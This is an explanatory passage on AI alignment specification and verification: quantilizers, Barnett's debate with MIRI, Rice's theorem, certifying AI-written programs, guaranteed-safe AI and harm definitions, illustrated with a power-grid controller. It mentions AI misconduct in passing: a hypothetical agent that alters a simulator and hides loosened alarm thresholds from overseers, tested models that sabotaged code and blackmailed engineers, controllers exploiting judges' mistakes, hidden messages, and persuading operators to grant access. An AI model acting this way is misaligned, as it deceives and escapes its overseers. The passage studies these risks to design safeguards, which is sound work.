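Quantilizers work poorly for repeated decisions. A controller that picks from the top 10% of actions at each of five steps can make a particular sequence of choices 100,000 times as likely as the operators would. If that sequence causes the blackout in the example, the guarantee gives no useful protection. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to a series of decisions, with an algorithm about as fast as ordinary planning, but it assumes that the costs are independent. According to MIRI,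 quantilizers also perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. It is also unclear how to make a neural network behave like a quantilizer, and a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training one an open problem.

The larger drawback is that a quantilizer rarely does anything its operators would rarely do. If none of the operators' plans include a cure for cancer, the best 10% of those plans will not include one either, and finding such a cure was the reason for wanting a consequentialist objective.

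### An objective that keeps changing

The specification-complexity theorem depends on the designer fixing the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, so the proxy needs information about a million groups of outcomes. In the simple case, a designer who could wait to see which group was attainable would only need to identify a good outcome in that group, which takes 2.3 bits if b is 0.01 and 499 bits if b is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

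Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can clearly do better than fixing a proxy in advance. They suggest that the designer could comment on what the agent does, that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and that it could infer from the environment what the designer wants. The cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is one model of this. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when continual learning prevents catastrophe to future work.

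This reduces what a designer must specify only if people can judge an outcome before it happens. If the grid's coding agent had asked its overseers to approve the looser alarm thresholds, they would have looked at test results from a simulator that the agent had altered.

### Barnett's argument

Some of the information may already exist in a usable form. Language models learn from a great deal of writing, much of it about what people want, and under the theorem that information counts too if it ends up in the proxy. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters occupies a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which is an upper limit on the information in any objective it stores. That is 16,000 times the 500 million bits in the table but far below the millions of terabytes that Marklund and colleagues have in mind, so whether such a model could hold enough depends on the choice of b and p.

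Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had already made specification much easier than researchers at MIRI had predicted. He separates three things:

1. An AI understands what people value.
2. People have an explicit function that tells them how good any outcome is. MIRI's researchers called obtaining one the *value identification* problem.
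3. An AI cares about making that function's value high.

Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers always expected a clever AI to understand human values. But he cites papers and talks in which they presented value identification as hard in its own right. In 2017 Soares retold the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room after Mickey orders it to fill a cauldron, and called it fairly realistic for a fictional AI. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

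Unlike the broom, GPT-4, a leading model when Barnett wrote, generally did what people meant. When they asked it whether an outcome was good, it usually gave a sensible answer that they could read. Barnett expected that such a model could soon serve as a "human value function" about as reliable as an average person. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. A commenter on *General alignment plus human values or alignment via human* had already said that GPT-3, an earlier model, possibly knew more about human values than the commenter did. The commenter doubted that an AI needs to learn all of those values, since it could do whatever a well-motivated person would do in its position.

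### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, replied that their main worry had always been whether an AI would care about human values. Years before, Bensinger had summarized this as "the genie knows but doesn't care". Soares wrote that most of the alignment problem is directing a powerful mind at any goal at all, and that choosing the goal is a much smaller part. He recalled people arguing that an AI could of course work out human values by reading Wikipedia and observing some humans. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language before it matched people in general scientific ability.

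Barnett answered that Bensinger's essay describes a different failure from the one its title now suggests. The AI in the essay cares a great deal about the utility function it was given and maximises it exactly, but it ignores what the programmers meant, which is a failure of specification. A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept his view. He thought many people around 2015 had feared an AI that would rigidly pursue a subtly wrong goal, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended.

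The quotations support Barnett on the history, since MIRI's researchers did describe specification as hard, even if they thought it the smaller part of the problem. But the two sides do not always mean the same thing by "human values". Researchers can compare a model's answers with what people say when asked, but not with what people would want after long reflection, which is what coherent extrapolated volition refers to. Barnett regards that as an ideal to hope for, and thinks ordinary human judgement is enough to avoid disaster.

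In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares focus on what a trained system will want. They often compare training to natural selection, which produced people who mostly do not care about spreading their genes. Carlsmith replies that selection could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, since early humans had no such concept. But language models have to understand words like "helpfulness" and "honesty" early, and he thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. He accepts that a model may understand a concept without being motivated by it. For example, the models that sabotaged code and, in tests, blackmailed engineers presumably knew that people would object.

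### A model's judgement as the specification

Barnett's "human value function" matters for a formal specification even if no AI pursues it. As with the companies' written principles, designers could define ψ as the probability that a particular language model approves of the controller's actions. Problems arise when the controller searches for plans that the model will approve.

Suppose the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. If a controller can try 1,000 variants of a harmful plan, and the judge's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that the judge approves at least one is 63%. With 5,000 variants, the chance is over 99%. Even if the controller is not malicious, an ordinary search for high scores will find the judge's mistakes, as it does with a learned label for "emergency".

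*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the most troublesome case *adversarial Goodhart*, in which agents intelligently manipulate the proxy. Tests are likely to miss it, because an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over, and an adversary produced by the system's own search does not appear until the search is powerful enough. Good answers to ordinary questions, which are Barnett's main evidence, therefore reveal little about how a judge would do against a system that looks for the judge's mistakes. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, and that may be a fair reading of the older essays. But human judgement is also unreliable against this kind of manipulation, as successful frauds show.

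The judge also sees only a description of an outcome. If the controller writes the description, it can leave out the loosened alarm thresholds, and even a judge with perfect values would then approve. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues avoids this if the descriptions come from the verifier's world model, but that model must then include everything the judge would want to know.

Designers can combine a judge with a limit on the search. Suppose the controller draws 100 plans from the operators' usual distribution and the judge picks the one it rates highest. Even if the judge ranked the plans in exactly the wrong order, a blackout would be at most 100 times as likely as under the operators. If one in 100,000 of the operators' plans causes a blackout, the chance is at most one in 1,000. This limit holds regardless of how well the judge models human values, which affects only how good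 the chosen plan is likely to be.

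## What cannot be checked, and what partial specifications guarantee

Even with a perfect specification, a designer would still need to check whether a given system satisfies it. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can answer certain simple questions for every program, and several recent papers apply those results to alignment. Others argue that no fixed statement of the goal could be complete.

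### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm D existed, someone could write a program G that reads the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own code. G then runs for ever if D answers yes and stops if D answers no. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of what D answers, so D is wrong about G and cannot exist.

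In 1953 Henry Rice showed that the same limit applies to almost any question about what a program does. His theorem concerns properties of a program's *behaviour*, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs, and excludes only properties that every program has or that none has. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. For a grid controller it goes like this:

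1. Choose a property, such as "returns a safe switching plan for every weather forecast", and a program q that has it.
2. Take any program x and any input w. Write a new program that receives a forecast, runs x on w, and passes the forecast to q only if x stops.
3. If x stops, the new program behaves exactly like q and has the property. If x runs for ever, the new program never returns a plan, so it lacks the property.
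4. A tool that could judge every program would therefore also reveal whether x stops, and Turing showed that no tool can always do that.

So no single procedure gives the right verdict on every program. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, a simple search can settle whether a controller's code contains an instruction to open breaker 7. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs, and Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, call it a misreading to think it does.

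The usual method for such a proof is to find an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, that no step of the program can break, and that rules out the accident. Suppose a hospital has two supply lines, each with a breaker, and the two breakers must never be open together. If the controller opens one only after confirming that the other is closed, and handles one order at a time, "at most one of the two is open" is an invariant. An engineer can check this from the code without tracing any run, and the proof covers every run, however long. Kang and Kim add that the method does not work for every safe program, because in any given mathematical theory some true statements of this kind have no proof.

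Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, proves that no algorithm can decide whether systems that can run any program satisfy a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs. For simple neural networks, in which information flows only from input to output, the question is decidable but NP-hard, so no known algorithm answers it quickly in all cases. Großmann points out that results like these limit general procedures for certifying alignment in open-ended conditions, and that particular systems or properties may still be easy to verify.

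*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) reports a 2026 proof by Szasz that, for open-ended tasks, deciding whether a system has achieved what someone intended is at least as hard as deciding whether a program stops. No tool could therefore correctly determine, for every possible grid controller, whether it will one day do what the operators wanted. A tool could still do this for some controllers, or for a task with a deadline.

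### Certificates for programs that an AI writes

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who receives programs from an AI assistant and decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for programs to allow and another for programs to refuse. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The gatekeeper has no time limit when searching for a certificate.

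| Rule | On the grid | Can one rulebook cover every violation? | Can one cover every compliant program? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety: never perform a forbidden operation | Never open both of the hospital's breakers | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same thing whatever the secret is | A public report reads the same whether or not a site is a secret military base | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every request | Every operator gets an answer | No | No |

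A certificate that a program breaks the safety rule is a number of steps, because anyone can run the program for that long and watch both breakers open. No similar scheme can certify every safe program, since a program that has kept to the rule for a million steps may break it at the next. Confidentiality is harder because two versions of a report may agree so far and differ later, and an observer can't tell whether a report has ended or is just slow to continue. Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover exactly those categories of behaviour that a finite record of events can settle, whatever happens afterwards.

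Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook will not certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook, opens the breakers if it finds one, and otherwise does nothing. If the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, it can't certify this one, so the program does nothing and is safe. The program is slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code. When he built such programs for four simple checkers, each was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

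A time limit makes every rule in the table decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the time is up. But a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts, so a gatekeeper that answers well before the time limit will be wrong about some program. In the worst case, reading the code is not much quicker than running it in isolation. Real computers are finite, which makes questions about them decidable in principle, but a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, and for a single kilobyte that number has more than 2,000 digits.

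Pérez-Acle also tested gatekeepers on 2.2 million randomly generated programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A gatekeeper that ran each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, while one that ran each for 128 steps missed none. When he instead wrote a program to defeat each gatekeeper, every gatekeeper that stopped short of the time limit was wrong, at every limit he tried. He concludes that the obstacle comes from adversaries and is rare otherwise, and he does not claim that today's AI agents fail in this way. But an AI's programs are not random, and an AI trained to get programs past a gatekeeper has in effect searched for the gatekeeper's mistakes, as a language model does with a reward model.

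### Building only what can be checked

The standard reply to undecidability is that designers can choose which programs to build, so nobody needs to judge every possible one. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to prove that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They add that designers can combine operations already proved aligned to build an unlimited number of systems with proofs of alignment. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt after a finite number of steps. Kang and Kim likewise recommend building a system so that its safety is proved before deployment.

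Pérez-Acle states precisely what this requires. Let P be the programs that the rules permit and O the ones that the gatekeeper has a duty to admit. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

which means that A contains everything in O and nothing outside P. Whether A includes any of the other permitted programs doesn't matter. The Linux operating system works this way with eBPF, small programs that users can add to its core. It admits those that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

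However, the list may reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine with three, four or five states, using the crudest safe list, which accepts a machine only if it contains no forbidden operation. It accepted 72% of the safe machines with three states but only 47% of those with five. The share accepted by the equivalent list for confidentiality fell from 35% to 11%. A more sophisticated list would accept more safe machines, and designers can write safe programs in a form the checker will accept.

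This reply answers the undecidability results well, but for alignment it assumes that someone can say what an aligned operation is. It also works only for properties that still hold when operations are combined. Suppose the hospital has three supply lines, and the designers have proved that opening any one breaker is acceptable because the other two lines can carry the load. Three such orders in a row would cut the hospital off. The designers can prevent this by requiring that at least one breaker stay closed, but only if they think of the hospital when writing the specification.

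### Arguments that no fixed statement is complete

Undecidability limits our ability to check a statement, but it doesn't stop us from writing one. Pérez-Acle stresses that all his rules have short, exact definitions in ordinary arithmetic, although no set of certificates covers them. Spizzirri reports a stronger claim from Szasz. If a task can't be finitely described, Szasz argues, no finite description of prohibited behaviours can match what someone intended, and a capable enough optimiser will always find the difference.

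If the operators' intentions have no finite description, then no finite text can capture them, so the argument depends mainly on whether human intentions are like that. A definition such as Christiano's, which refers to what a simulated person would conclude, is finite and does not list behaviours. It seems to avoid the argument, but nobody can compute it.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an outside, ambiguous concept like "harm" must be incomplete. Let H(O) be the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a situation is harmful, and I(O; R) the part of that uncertainty that a set of rules R removes. The ratio

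I(O; R) / H(O)

is 1 only if the rules settle every case. Suppose half of all situations on the grid are harmful, so that H(O) is one bit, and that the rules settle 90% of situations and leave the others as likely to be harmful as not. The ratio is then 0.9.

If people's use of the word "harm" leaves some cases unsettled, no precise rule can agree with it everywhere, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. This doesn't mean that the unsettled cases are common or important. Incomplete rules can be safe. In this example, a controller that avoided every unsettled situation would never cause harm, and would needlessly avoid only 5% of situations. Westhofen and colleagues took this approach with the strict versions of vague traffic rules. The approach fails when every available option is unsettled, as in a shortage where each plan leaves someone without power.

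Spizzirri's argument is broader and rests on three premises:

- *Facts about what people do cannot determine what ought to happen.* This is David Hume's point. Someone who prefers answer A to answer B may be acting on a moral commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the record looks the same.
- *Human values have no common measure.* Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality conflict and that there are no correct weights for trading them off.
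- *A system changes the world for which people wrote its goal.* Suppose developers train an assistant to get consent before it acts. Its users grow attached to it and approve things they would otherwise have refused. The training never distinguished approval from free approval, because nobody had needed the distinction.

Spizzirri argues that the partial remedies for each problem undermine one another. More data about people's choices might narrow the gap between facts and values, but the data will contain conflicting values. A designer might keep several objectives instead of one, but the meanings of those objectives will shift as the system operates. Spizzirri accepts that this does not prove every fixed specification must fail, and that such specifications are often adequate for limited, task-specific systems that people monitor.

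Hume's point matters much less for "do what the overseers intend" than for "benefit humanity", because intentions are facts about people, and the designers supply the "ought" themselves when they decide to serve those people. Inferring the intentions from behaviour is still hard, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give. Berlin's view is controversial among philosophers, and it excludes only a complete ranking of outcomes, so a specification can still forbid some outcomes and leave the others unranked. Spizzirri answers that the system still has to choose when it acts, by a hidden weighting, at random, or by asking someone. Choosing at random between two acceptable plans does no damage, but in a severe shortage there may be no acceptable plan.

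The premise about a changing world is the hardest to answer for general-purpose systems that run for years. Dalrymple and colleagues propose limited deployments, after which a system must pass verification again. Spizzirri rejects regular updates as replacing "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". But if a guarantee lasts only a week, the snapshot has to stay accurate only for that week.

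Spizzirri would replace fixed goals with an "open specification", under which a system's values keep developing through its dealings with people. A verifier would then have no fixed property to prove. Spizzirri suggests checking the process instead, such as whether the system still responds to reasons in unfamiliar situations, but admits that the rules for monitoring the process might themselves become fixed. Spizzirri writes that if nobody can prevent this, the idea may be incoherent.

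### Specifications that a system can satisfy completely

Designers who cannot write a complete specification can still specify part of what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues want that part to be a goal the system can fully meet and then stop, such as "keep the yearly risk of a blackout below one in ten thousand".

The benefit disappears if the designers pair the limit with an open-ended objective, such as "at the lowest possible cost". Riskier plans are usually cheaper, so the system will take as much risk as the limit allows. It will also favour plans whose risk the world model underestimates. Suppose the verifier accepts 10,000 plans, and the model underestimates the risk of ten of them by a factor of 100 because it doesn't account for some maintenance that those plans skip. Skipping maintenance saves money, so the cheapest accepted plan is probably one of the ten, and its true risk could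 be as high as one in a hundred.

If the system instead picked an accepted plan at random, it would choose one of the ten only once in a thousand times, and the overall risk would be at most

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

which is barely above the limit. The operators would pay more for their electricity in return. As with the quantilizers in the last section, the protection comes from not searching hard for the best-scoring plan.

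### Defining harm

"Cause no harm" would be a more ambitious partial specification. The definition of harm that the first section described in words comes from Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who published it in 2022. If an event brought about outcome o, and some alternative event would have brought about o′, the event harmed the person affected when

u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′)

where u is the person's utility and d is the default, the utility that is normal in the situation.

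The default handles a case that is a problem for simpler definitions. Someone buys golf clubs as a surprise for a friend, then decides to keep them. The friend is worse off than if the gift had gone ahead, so a definition that only compared the two outcomes would count this as harm. Suppose the friend's utility is 0.5 without the clubs and 0.6 with them. People do not normally receive golf clubs, so the default d is 0.5. The friend's utility is not below the default, so the friend was not harmed, which is what most people would say.

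The case is harder when a village has had no electricity since a storm a month ago, and the controller now has enough spare capacity to reconnect it but doesn't. The controller is harming the village every day if d represents an ordinary supply, but not if d represents the village's condition over the last month. Some people would say that the controller is only failing to help, and others would see no real difference between that and harm.

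Setting d to whatever has been usual lately also creates a loophole, because a controller that lets the service decline slowly lowers the standard for judging later cuts. A fixed minimum standard, such as regulators set for some services, would prevent this. Most of what people care about has no such standard, so the method is more useful for electricity than for a goal like "benefit humanity".

### Limits on access and action

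Many useful properties need no definition of harm because they concern only what a system can reach or do. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives two examples, an agent using only approved services and an agent staying within its refund limit. By Rice's theorem, no tool can determine for every program whether it has either property by analysing its behaviour. But a designer can make the agent send all its requests through a gate that refuses any that are not allowed. The designer then has to verify only the gate and show that the agent cannot bypass it. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) offers machine-checked proofs for a design of this kind, in which it is always decidable whether an instruction passes through the gate.

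It also proves that no such restriction can make it decidable whether a system's answers to factual questions are correct, since that depends on the world outside the program. This is roughly the boundary between the partial specifications that engineers can already enforce and the open-ended ones:

| Property | What would enforce or check it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The controller opens no breaker without an operator's electronic signature | A gate that holds the only key to the breakers | Whether the operator should have signed |
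| It spends at most £1 million a day | A gate that adds up payments before releasing them | Whether it spends the money well |
| No line carries more than a set current | A relay on each line | Which customers lose supply when a line trips |
| It never misleads the operators | Needs a model of what they believe | |
| It leaves nobody worse off than they should be | Needs a definition of "should" | |

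Because no specification of harm is complete, Young proposes verifiable physical limits that hold whatever the software does. A relay is this kind of limit because it responds to the current in the line, so no argument or program can keep it closed, although someone could still tamper with it.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Critics of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework mostly accept such limits and doubt that the approach will go much further. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that a proof that assumes exact arithmetic does not cover the rounded arithmetic the model uses.

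He objects that the three-part framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and working out why it would or wouldn't.

The Mars rover Perseverance shows what verification usually covers. Before it landed in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to prove that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults. The proof did not cover the parachute, the weather or a broken transistor. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software.

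The gap between a model and the world is much wider in biology. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Defenders of the proposal answer that a machine could instead prove that it won't make any pathogen on a list of known ones. That seems feasible, but it is a different guarantee that doesn't cover new pathogens.

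Advocates of the framework also have a more general reply. A world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as the truth always lies within what it allows. A model that says only "demand tomorrow will be between 30 and 45 gigawatts" is imprecise, but a plan that works for every value in the range will work tomorrow if the range is right. The advocates add several safeguards:

- A monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens, and hands control to a simpler system if they disagree.
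- The verifier doesn't have to prove that the new controller is safe for ever. It is enough to prove, a step or two ahead, that the old controller could still recover from whatever the new one does.
- If a task has several correct answers, an AI could hide a message in its choice among them. If the verifier also proves that the answer is unique, the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit.
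- The specification lists the states that the system must not enter, which is easier than describing everything people prefer.

These are good answers for a power grid. Critics have replied that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the method is feasible, but call for rigorous guarantees about current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. The advocates have in mind systems that may be too dangerous to talk to, because they could exploit human psychology. One critic asked what a sound model of human psychology would look like. A model that allowed people to do anything would be sound, but it would include an operator whom the AI had persuaded to give it access. The verifier could then prove very little, unless the designers had made sure that no operator's access was enough to cause a disaster.

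The UK's Safeguarded AI programme has chosen targets that suit the method, such as energy grids, and proofs about ordinary software take far less work than they did when Hatfield-Dodds gave his talk. But his objection about the world model still applies.

Kang and Kim work out exactly what remains uncertain after a verifier has accepted a proof of safety:

- *The verifier might accept something that isn't a proof.* Lean, the language that Anthropic used for Fermat's Last Theorem, has had this problem. Version 4.32.1 fixed a fault in its kernel, the small program that checks proofs, which an OpenAI model had helped to find. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to derive a contradiction.
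- *The mathematical theory might be inconsistent*, in which case it proves false statements too. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.
- *The definitions might not express what people mean by "safe".*
- *The model might not match the deployed system.*

The risk from the first two is small and shrinks as people recheck proofs with other verifiers. An adversary is likely to look for mismatches between the model and the deployed system, which it can test for by attacking the system. For goals such as "do what the overseers intend", the definitions are the main difficulty.

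### How far this is from doing what the overseers intend

Suppose the grid has 20 switches, giving about a million possible settings. Limits on line loads and a rule protecting hospitals exclude all but 2,000 of them. On a particular evening, the operators would accept 100 of those. A controller that chose at random among the permitted settings would pick an acceptable one only one time in twenty. On a quiet night, the operators might accept nearly all the permitted settings, and the rules would then be enough. In a shortage, the rules leave open the choices the operators care about most, such as which district loses power.

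More rules would narrow the gap, but each one needs the same validation, and a rule can also exclude what the operators want. Operators sometimes choose to overload a line for ten minutes, accepting some wear, to avoid cutting off a hospital. If the specification forbids all overloads, a controller that provably satisfies it can't do this. The designers could permit an overload whenever an operator authorises it, but the line's protection would then depend on the operators' judgment.

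An approval rule like this one comes closest to the original goal. Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require the system to do something visible before it acts, because a finite record can confirm that it did so. "Obtain a signed approval before opening any breaker" is such a rule. A designer could prove that the controller never acts without a signature. The proof would not cover whether the operator understood the plan, whether the controller had described it fairly, or whether a plan the operator never saw would have served the hospital better.
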